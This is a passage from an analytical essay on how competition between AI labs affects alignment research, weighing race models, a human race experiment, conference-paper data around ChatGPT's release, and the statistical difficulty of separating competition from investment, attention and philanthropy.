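Measuring attention would not be enough by itself in this simple version, because any two years with the same investment and attention must also have the same competition, which leaves nothing to compare. The analyst also needs something else that changes investment and affects alignment research only through investment, perhaps interest rates. She then gets the correct −0.3 if she holds both investment and attention fixed. If she still can't measure attention, the other source of variation reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For example, her estimate would be −0.9 if attention were unrelated to competition and accounted for half of the variation in investment that competition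 doesn't explain.

Leaving investment out of the analysis avoids this error, and it gives the correct total effect of +0.3 as long as attention and competition are unrelated. But ChatGPT's release probably increased both. If attention rose by one point with every point of competition, the analyst would also attribute to competition the 1.5 points of alignment work that each point of attention adds, and her estimate would be +1.8.

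| What the analyst does | Her estimate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores investment; attention is unrelated to competition | +0.3 | Total: +0.3 |
| Ignores investment; attention rises with competition | +1.8 | Total: +0.3 |
| Controls for investment and attention; interest rates also vary | −0.3 | Direct: −0.3 |
| Controls for investment only; attention explains half of its other variation | −0.9 | Direct: −0.3 |
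| Controls for investment only; attention explains all of its other variation | −1.5 | Direct: −0.3 |

Two careful people could therefore report estimates of +1.8 and −1.5 from the same years of data. More years of data would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

### Which effect matters for ending the race

The effect of ending the race on alignment work depends on what would happen to investment. If investment stayed at its present level, the direct effect would apply. In the example, removing 10 points of competition would then add 3 points of alignment work, because the labs could move people back from products. If all the investment that competition had brought in disappeared too, the total effect would apply, and alignment work would fall by 3 points. If half of that investment disappeared, alignment work would stay the same.

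The forms of cooperation that Felstead lists could differ a lot in how they affect investment. Labs that share computing power for safety work could keep raising money much as before. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold might scare off investors if they expected the pause to last. Felstead also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. That would end one rivalry, but the leading project would probably keep its investors.

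The result may also change over time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and companies can't always cancel such commitments quickly. Researchers could also keep studying existing models. So the change in alignment research might be close to the direct effect soon after the race ended, and would move towards the total effect if investors later withdrew.

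Even good estimates of d, e and m from past years might not apply if competition eases, because they would describe what happened as it grew. Investors who put in money when a rival appeared won't necessarily take the same amount out when the labs compete less. Some might even invest more, since a lab that no longer has to outspend its competitors could be more profitable.

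## What race models and experiments say

Economists and others have built several models of companies racing to develop AI. In a model, researchers can add a rival and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do in the real industry. How much we can learn about alignment research from the result depends on whether the firms in the model can choose how much safety work to do, and on what happens to their money when a rival appears.

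### Races without budgets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

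Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team wins one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and its AI is then more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the five teams is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster, so it has less to lose from carelessness, but it gains as much as before from a little extra speed.

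Adding teams to a race can reduce safety effort and still lower the risk of disaster, so a result about risk can't be read as a result about safety effort. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams skimp on safety. For this case, with e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive imply that going from two teams to five lowers the average safety level from 0.85 to 0.70, but also lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. The probability falls because the winner of five is more likely to be a team strong enough to be careful and still win.

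Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts from similar ingredients and finds that two rivals are the worst case. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger but raise the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone. A single developer would choose tighter restrictions than competitors do, but beyond two competitors, each additional one makes the others more careful. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what the catastrophe would cost a player, and the contest strongly favours the strongest product. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% probability of catastrophe with two players and 32% with five. (These figures describe the safest outcome that can sustain itself. Maximum recklessness by everyone can sustain itself too, since a player gains nothing by being careful alone.)

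The two models differ mainly in who can cause the disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can, so each team's responsibility shrinks as rivals join. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone. That player's own life or business is at risk however many competitors there are, and a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide the contest when there are more of them. Polborn's result holds only if players value the prize no more than they fear the catastrophe.

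Neither model includes money. In both, precautions make a team slower or its product weaker but don't cost anything, and a new rival can't attract investors who then pay for more safety staff. The models can therefore show at most the direct effect of competition. They also deal with precautions on a particular project, whereas researchers elsewhere can often read and use alignment research.

### Speed and safety from one budget

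*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. The number of firms and the resources of each firm can vary independently, so the model separates competition from investment in theory.

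The first case is an industry with fixed total resources, in which each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed as more firms divide the pool. In an invented example, two firms have 50 units each and spend 30% on safety, which makes 30 units of safety work. If five firms split the same 100 units and each spends 20% on safety, safety work falls to 20 units. Competition accounts for the whole fall, because total resources are unchanged.

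Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms stays the same and each gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, changes sign at a critical market size. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer players, so market size here appears to mean the number of firms. Below the critical size, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI, so it plausibly has good reason to spend part of any extra resources on making AGI safe. Above it, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good, but races anyway.

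Dziuda argues that firms behave this way because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they raced, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result from a model of when firms invest and deploy. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competitive pressure makes firms move as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money. Both results make it harder to argue that fear of catastrophe alone would lead competing labs to do enough safety work.

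Changing the number of firms while keeping the pool fixed gives a version of the previous section's d, and changing the resources of a fixed number of firms gives a version of e. The model has no equivalent of m, the amount of investment that competition brings in, because its builders set the resources themselves. In the example with invented numbers, more firms lowered the safety share from 30% to 20%. With the share held at 20%, total safety work would still rise if competition enlarged the pool by more than half, since 20% of 150 units equals 30% of 100.

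A model can also hold investment fixed per firm instead of across the industry. Suppose that three new firms join the original two and each brings its own 50 units. The pool grows to 250 units, and a safety share of 20% yields 50 units of safety work. That is 20 units more than the two original firms produced, even though the safety share has fallen just as it did with a fixed pool. Entry therefore increases safety work when each firm's resources are held fixed, but reduces it when the industry's total is. The real industry is probably somewhere in between, because new research companies have raised money of their own, but some of it might otherwise have gone to older labs.

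The effect of a new competitor also depends on who it is. UChicago Harris reports that a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. A private firm that convincingly committed to slower, safer development should have a similar effect on its rivals. The number of competitors is therefore a poor measure of competitive pressure if some of them have made such commitments.

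The result about extra resources needs more careful interpretation than the one about a fixed pool, where more spending on speed necessarily means less on safety. When each firm's budget grows, spending on both can rise, so a higher risk of doom doesn't by itself show that firms did less safety work. Gan also notes that the model is static, because firms divide their resources only once. A real lab can put speed first for a year and move people to alignment after an accident.

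### When customers punish failures

The models described so far give a large reward to whoever comes first. Tsoy describes a more ordinary market in which failures damage a firm's reputation or lead to fines. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss. The supplier chooses how much to invest in safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then pay for more training on its own data before deciding how much to sell. More training data makes failures rarer, with diminishing returns.

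An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. When it decides how much to invest, it counts the sales it gains but not the sales its rivals lose, which explains Tsoy's finding that competing firms invest more than is best for their industry. Suppose two agencies sell moderately similar products in a market of 1,000 consumers, and each agency has a cost of 0.4 per sale. Under Tsoy's profit formula, ignoring the supplier's fee, each earns a profit of 57.6. If one invests in safety training that cuts its cost to 0.3, its profit before paying for the training rises by 28.4, while its rival's falls by 6.2. The agency would therefore pay up to 28.4 for training that adds only 22.2 to their joint profit.

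The comparison is between what competing agencies choose and what would be most profitable for the industry as a whole, roughly what a cartel would choose. Comparing few competitors with many could give a different result.

The result doesn't apply directly to frontier labs, because they most resemble the supplier in Tsoy's model, which may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits of a safer model. Tsoy discusses competition between suppliers only briefly, in an appendix. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell chatbots directly to customers, so they may have some of the agencies' incentives. But in the model, nobody gains by finishing first and additional safety training never makes the product less useful, so it leaves out two of the main reasons to expect crowding out.

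Competition may encourage some kinds of alignment research and discourage others. For example, a lab might respond to a competitor by training its chatbot to stop inventing legal advice and postponing a study of how to supervise systems more capable than people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but that AI companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. The evidence for neglect includes reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are suggestive, but they don't show what those firms would have done without rivals.

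The same paper points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality. This makes Tsoy's prediction difficult to test, because work that helps a chatbot follow instructions could appear in a company's accounts under either heading.

### Models in which safety work can't respond

Some recent models describe the race in more detail but fix safety work in advance. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5% whatever they choose, and customers get the rest. A lab that goes faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists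 in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the same capability research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff.

The slower labs learn much more about safety before they finish. Safety knowledge accumulates at 0.086 units a month, so they would have about 5.9 units after 69 months, compared with about 1.6 after 18. This gap of almost three quarters comes entirely from the extra time. Labs learn equally fast each month whether they race or not, because the model holds their safety share fixed.

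The paper does vary the number of labs, and the effect again depends on what it holds fixed. If the industry's total danger stays the same as labs join, each lab races harder because it is responsible for less of the danger. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into capability research, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. Even then, the computing power this frees goes to customers rather than safety, because the paper fixes the safety share at 5%.

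Gan's companion paper on computing power lets the safety share change but includes only one lab. A regulator allows that lab to delay each new capability by up to 12 months, and this deadline represents the threat of a rival that might overtake it. The paper is useful for deciding how to fund safety research but not for comparing different levels of competition.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold (their example is the state of alignment research) rises at a constant rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

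In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whether firms race or pause, so competition can't affect the progress of alignment research. The model does provide another example of reverse causation, in which alignment research affects competition. Faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to restrain themselves, because they don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. The model has only two firms, so it can't show what a third would do.

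### An experiment that always had a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online for a simple race in which each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe.

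The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know exactly when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had chosen it in half the rounds.

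Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance their prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% group than in the 60% group. They found no significant difference. Nor did people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, significantly predict their choices. (They added the 10% group later.)

The scoring may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 each if both play Safe throughout.

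The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice. If such a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that share would rise to about 65%.

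The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for first-round choices and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating the copying result as causal. Each player's choices depend on everything earlier in the race, so an aggressive start could lead both players to choose Unsafe later.

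The experiment's main limitation for the question of lab competition is that it never varied the competition. Every participant had exactly one rival and the same prize to win. Someone playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe, because it paid more in every round. Testing whether a rival made people less careful would have required a group without one, perhaps with a prize for covering a set distance. The results are also about caution rather than alignment research, because safe development in this game produces no knowledge that anyone else can use.

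### Possible signs, unknown sizes

The direction of the effect depends on the assumptions:

| Source | What varies | What stays fixed | Effect on safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams | How capability varies; there are no budgets | Each team takes fewer precautions, unless all are already fully safe |
| Polborn | Number of players | Value of the prize; there are no budgets | Fewest precautions with two rivals, if the prize matters no more than the catastrophe |
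| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms | The industry's total resources | Less safety work |
| Tsoy | Competing firms or joint profit | One supplier; no prize for speed | More among competing firms, perhaps too little at the supplier |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Number of labs | Safety share | None, by assumption |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms' speed | Two firms; rate of safety progress | None, by assumption |

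Competition is most likely to reduce safety work when being first is very valuable and precautions slow a firm down, and most likely to increase it when customers notice failures and can easily switch to another firm. A lab can face the first set of conditions in its race towards AGI and the second in its chatbot business at the same time, so we can't tell from the conditions alone which effect is larger.

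Even when the sign of the effect is clear, its size can depend on the enmity between teams, which nobody has measured. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If µ = 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, going from two teams to five lowers each team's safety level by 0.3 when enmity is 1, by 0.6 when it is 0.5, and not at all when it is 0.2. OpenAI's view of Anthropic is hard to place on this scale and might well differ between its executives and its researchers.

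Putting realistic-looking numbers into a model doesn't remove the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a number for how much a lab's chance of winning the prize depends on its speed. The paper gets this number by assuming that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then working backwards. If the model's 18-month period were shorter than about 13 months, no value would produce that 50%. The calculation shows how strong the incentive to race must be if the assumptions are right, but it doesn't measure how strongly real labs respond to their rivals.

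## Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT

Safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, the largest jump in the series. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, and other companies had hurried to catch up. Investment, public attention and philanthropy were also changing in those years, so attributing the jump to competition requires knowing how much each of them changed, and when.

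### Yearly measures of the four causes

The table below uses two measures of competition. The first is how many frontier developers existed by each year, out of the five whose computing power Epoch AI estimates. The second is how long the top model keeps the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Corporate investment comes from Stanford HAI, OpenAI's computing power (in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip) from Epoch AI, and philanthropic funding from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Dashes mark years that a series doesn't cover.

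| Year | Developers | Typical lead | Corporate AI investment ($ billion) | OpenAI's chips at year end | Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | – | 103 | – | – | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3 | – | 222 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 4 | – | 361 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4 | – | 253 | – | – | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 5 | about a year | 201 | 103,000 | – | 1.5% |
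| 2024 | 5 | about 7 weeks | 253 | 386,000 | 168 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 5 | about 7 weeks | 582 | 1,743,000 | 351 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (incomplete) | 5 | about 7 weeks | – | – | over 1,000 expected | 8.3% |

Developers are easy to count, but their number is not a very informative measure of competition. DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory already existed in 2019; Anthropic followed in 2021 and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in 2023. The list dates from 2026, so it omits any competitor that had already given up. The number also hasn't changed since 2023, although few people would say that competition has stayed the same.

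The time a model stays in the lead changes much more. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and that by the summer of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, with each lead lasting a median of about seven weeks.

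Some of those changes had little to do with rivalry. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead from OpenAI's own o3. Others may be measurement error. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and the model it displaced, OpenAI's o1, at 142.7, but the 90% ranges overlap. A third possible measure is how many organisations produce the most advanced systems. Stanford HAI finds that these systems increasingly come from a small number of organisations, which would usually be a sign of weaker rather than stronger competition.

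The measures of investment differ too. Corporate AI investment fell by 21% in 2023. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Whether investment fell or grew just before the jump in safety papers therefore depends on the measure. Stanford HAI's total includes mergers and acquisitions ($214 billion of the $582 billion in 2025), which don't necessarily pay for any new research. It also leaves out most of what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres.

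Capital spending includes those data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that such spending has grown at a fairly steady 70% a year. Much of it has nothing to do with the labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while the rest went to uses such as choosing which posts to show people on Instagram.

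OpenAI's computing power is closer to what matters for alignment research, but that data begins at the end of 2023, so it doesn't cover the years before ChatGPT. A lab's spending can also reflect both the growth of investment and a rival catching up. Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

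The growth of philanthropic funding is uncertain, even though it should be the easiest to measure because foundations publish their grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses Coefficient Giving's public database and finds $46 million for AI safety in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, an increase of 38%. The foundation's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, which includes work on security and on training new people. Comparing that figure with the database's total for 2023 gives an increase of 265% and makes philanthropy appear to have boomed at the same time as safety papers.

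The database is also becoming less accurate, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, mainly because it generally leaves out money that the foundation directs on behalf of other donors. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought it might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Even if the totals were accurate, the timing would be misleading, because the foundation often records a multi-year grant in the year it makes it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the example of an $11 million grant to the research centre CHAI, which covered five years but was counted entirely in 2021.

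The table has no column for attention because the measures are crude. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses in 2017 and 102 in 2025, apparently at US congressional hearings on AI, but this reflects the attention of politicians, not doctoral students. Search volume reacts faster, but Google Trends reports it relative to a term's own peak, which shows when interest rose and not how many people were interested. Many people also search for ChatGPT just to open it, so the figure partly measures OpenAI's success with customers.

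### The size of the jump

A before-and-after design compares an outcome before and after an event and attributes the difference to the event. This assumes that the outcome would have continued as before without the event. If a café changes its coffee beans in June and sells less coffee in July, the cause could be the new beans or the hotter weather.

Even without any other events, the estimated jump in safety papers depends on how their share of accepted papers is assumed to have changed without ChatGPT. The 2024 conferences accepted 370 safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2023 level, they would have accepted 136, which gives a jump of 234 papers. But the share had grown by an average of 46% a year since 2019. If it had kept growing at that rate, they would have accepted 199, which gives a jump of 171.

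Some of the 171 may reflect a switch to studying language models more than a change of purpose. A researcher who used to fool image classifiers with altered photographs might now fool chatbots with strange prompts. Although the work is similar, the language model that sorted the papers would be more likely to count the second project as safety research, because its category emphasises frontier systems. ChatGPT could have increased the count this way without making anyone more concerned about safety.

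### Deadlines and project lengths

Papers appear long after researchers decide to write them. Suppose that a project takes six to twelve months from the first idea to submission. The deadlines then show roughly when the work behind each conference began:

| Conference | Papers due | Projects began |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | September 2021 – March 2022 |
| ICML 2023 | January 2023 | January – July 2022 |
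| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | May – November 2022 |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | September 2022 – March 2023 |
| ICML 2024 | February 2024 | February – August 2023 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | May – November 2023 |

ChatGPT could hardly have affected the papers at the 2023 conferences. The ICLR deadline passed two months before ChatGPT's release, and a six-month project begun the day after the release would have missed the NeurIPS deadline by about two weeks. For conference papers, 2023 is therefore a "before" year, even though ChatGPT was already out.

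Most of the papers accepted in 2024 would have begun between September 2022 and November 2023. Some began earlier, because the conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions and many papers get in on a second or third attempt. Each new attempt typically adds about four months.

A breakdown by conference could narrow the period further. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers overall. If that was also true in 2024, the share had already jumped among papers due in September 2023, and the cause was probably present by spring 2023.

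The frequent changes in which company had the leading model began too late to explain the jump. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead after the deadlines for two of the three 2024 conferences and only three months before the third. The faster improvement in frontier models also began too late, since Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates it to about April 2024. One company's model stayed in the lead while researchers did most of the work behind the jump.

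A defender of the rivalry explanation can reply that OpenAI knew other labs were spending 2023 building the models that overtook GPT-4. This is plausible, but it would make the length of the lead a late indicator of competitive pressure, and the other measure in the table, the number of developers, rose only from four to five.

Most papers at the 2025 conferences came from projects begun after GPT-4 had lost its lead. If changes of leader drove safety research, its share should have risen faster in 2025 than in 2024. It rose by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 the year before. This is slight evidence against that version of the rivalry explanation, though another cause could have weakened at the same time and hidden any effect of the change of leader.

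### Why the explanations predict similar dates

Deadlines are good for ruling out late events. They are much less useful for choosing among the events of late 2022 and 2023:

| Explanation | Event | First conference to show it, after a six-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | ChatGPT comes out, November 2022 | ICLR 2024 |
| Competition | Other labs start chasing OpenAI, early 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
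| Competition | GPT-4 loses its lead, February 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
| Investment | Microsoft agrees to put $10 billion into OpenAI, early 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
| Investment | Nvidia's AI sales quadruple over the course of 2023 | ICML 2024 |
| Philanthropy | A large safety funder collapses, November 2022 | ICLR 2024 (fewer papers) |
| Philanthropy | AI companies announce a $10 million safety fund, October 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 |

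The dates are close together partly because ChatGPT set off several of the changes. It attracted attention and rivals and, according to Epoch AI, started the boom in spending on AI computing. Any effects of attention, competition and investment would therefore have begun within a few months of one another. Project lengths vary by at least that much, so the resulting papers would have appeared at about the same time even if the causes had begun a few months apart.

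Each explanation also includes both fast and slow responses. A professor can change research topic the week she first tries ChatGPT. A student who tries it that winter and starts a doctoral programme the following autumn might not publish until 2025. Attention could therefore explain a jump in 2024, continued growth in 2025, or both. A new corporate team that takes a year to hire could produce the same pattern.

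Some of the money is hard to assign to any one explanation. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This was public money rather than philanthropy or commercial investment, and it probably owed a lot to public attention. The $10 million fund in the table came from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members compete with one another. In December 2023 OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants for technical safety research. An outside researcher who won one would acknowledge it in her paper as she would a philanthropic grant, even though it came from a lab competing with others.

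### Two shocks in November 2022

AI safety research lost one of its largest funders, the Future Fund, 19 days before ChatGPT appeared. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had financed the fund, which started making grants in February 2022. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that by August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August.

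The collapse also took away money that people had been counting on, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all the long-term causes the fund supported. Smaller donors replaced only part of it. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes four newer grantmakers that were together committing $8.5–9.7 million. Not all of that was for AI, and it was unclear how much was additional funding.

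A before-and-after comparison around November 2022 measures the combined effect of ChatGPT's release and the loss of FTX's money. If losing that money reduced the number of safety papers, then ChatGPT and its consequences must have added more than the observed increase of 171. How many more depends on how many papers $32 million would fund.

Open Philanthropy's record gives a rough cost per paper. The same overview puts Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety at about $336 million, and 120 of the conference papers credit it, which works out at $2.8 million per paper. At that price, the loss of the Future Fund's money would mean about 11 fewer papers, and the gross effect of ChatGPT would be 182 papers. If a paper instead cost $300,000 (an invented figure), the loss would be 107 papers and the gross effect 278. The first price is probably closer for conference papers, because most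 philanthropic money for safety pays for other things, such as salaries at organisations that publish reports. But some of the 120 papers came from later grants, and acknowledgments don't show which researchers were trained with grant money.

FTX's grants might have increased the number of papers in 2024. Someone who used a Future Fund grant in the summer of 2022 to learn interpretability could easily have published her first conference paper two years later. And if FTX's collapse pushed researchers out of nonprofits and into jobs at the labs, the bankruptcy, rather than competition, caused some of the growth in the labs' safety teams.

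### Four causes and eight years

An analyst might hope to separate the causes statistically, with one equation that predicts each year's safety share from competition, investment, attention and philanthropy together. This method, multiple regression, estimates the effect of competition from the part of its variation that the other three causes don't share. If little of the variation is left over, the estimate will be imprecise. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and it has a formula:

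variance of the estimated effect = σ² / ((n − 1) × s²) × 1 / (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of years, s² is the variance of competition over those years, and σ² is the variance in the safety share that comes from causes outside the equation. R² is the fraction of the variation in competition that the other three causes explain. If they explain none of it, the last factor is 1 and leaves the variance of the estimate unchanged. If they explain 96%, the factor is 1/0.04, or 25, which makes the standard error (the square root of the variance, and the usual measure of uncertainty) five times as large. If they explain all of it, the variance is infinite, and the analyst can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of the other three causes.

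An R² of 0.96 is plausible. The equation has three other causes, and the calendar year alone explains 89% of the variation in the number of developers between 2019 and 2025, so any one cause that grew by the same amount each year would triple the standard error by itself.

Suppose the true direct effect of competition is −0.3, as in the earlier invented example, and the standard error would be 0.1 without collinearity. Estimating five numbers (four effects and a starting level) from eight yearly points leaves only three degrees of freedom, so a 95% range extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction. It would run from about −0.6 to 0 without collinearity, and from −1.9 to +1.3 with an R² of 0.96, a range that includes both strong crowding out and a strong benefit.

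Dropping investment or attention from the equation would narrow the range, but the estimate for competition would then include some of the effect of whichever was dropped. Even with collinearity, the data may still show the combined effect of causes that rise together, but they can't show how much each one contributed.

The real data are more limited than the example, because only 2024 and 2025 have a figure in every column of the table at the start of this section, and attention has no column. Corporate investment has a figure for every year from 2019 to 2025, and its correlation with the safety share is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without 2025, a year of enormous deals, the correlation is only 0.16, so that one year produces nearly all of the apparent relationship.

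The result also depends on the assumed delay between investment and published papers. The correlation between each year's safety share and earlier investment is 0.25 with a one-year delay, 0.39 with two years and 0.81 with three. An analyst could defend a three-year delay because companies need time to hire and students need time to train, and would then attribute the 2024 jump to the 2021 investment peak, before ChatGPT was released. Another could defend no delay, and seven data points are too few to determine which is right.

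Such short series often can't even establish a trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the foundation's yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021 and found an increase of $9.3 million a year. But a series with no underlying trend would produce a slope at least that steep, up or down, about 11% of the time, so the increase doesn't pass the usual 5% threshold. That analysis only tested one variable for a trend, whereas an analyst of lab competition has to separate four causes with about the same number of years of data.

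### Monthly data

Monthly data would have 96 rows instead of 8, but conference papers cannot provide it because each conference has one main deadline a year. The three conferences produced 23 batches of papers from 2019 to the middle of 2026, so an analyst can get at most 23 rows from them. Preprints would give a true monthly series because researchers can post them at any time.

But neighbouring months are too similar to count as separate evidence. A lab that had strong rivals in March almost certainly had them in April. If competition and the number of preprints each keep 90% of their deviation from average from one month to the next, a standard approximation says that 96 months contain about as much information on how they are related as 10 independent observations:

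96 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10

If they keep 95%, the 96 rows are equivalent to 5 independent observations, fewer than the number of years the analyst started with. Treating all 96 as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Monthly data don't necessarily reduce collinearity either. If competition, investment and attention all grew steadily through 2023, they also grew together from January to February. The analyst could remove the shared trend by studying month-to-month changes instead of levels, but her estimate would then depend on the few months in which one cause moved sharply and the others didn't.

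The 17 changes of leader provide more events to compare, but no paper can be matched to any one leader. Leads lasted a median of seven weeks, so a project of six to twelve months spans about four to seven leaders. Separating the effects of FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release would also require data much finer than monthly, because both happened in November 2022, the most important month for this comparison.

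## Comparing AI companies with one another and with universities

The café owner who changed her beans in June could learn more if a second café across the street kept its old ones. If her sales fell from 200 cups a day to 170 while the other café's fell from 150 to 130, the weather presumably reduced sales at each café by about 20 cups a day, and the new beans reduced hers by the other 10.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in an exposed group with the change over the same period in an unexposed group. If companies are exposed to lab competition and universities aren't, the formula for the safety share is

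effect = (companies after − companies before) − (universities after − universities before)

The subtraction removes anything that changes both groups equally. It also removes permanent differences between the groups, so it wouldn't matter if the companies' safety share had always been three points higher.

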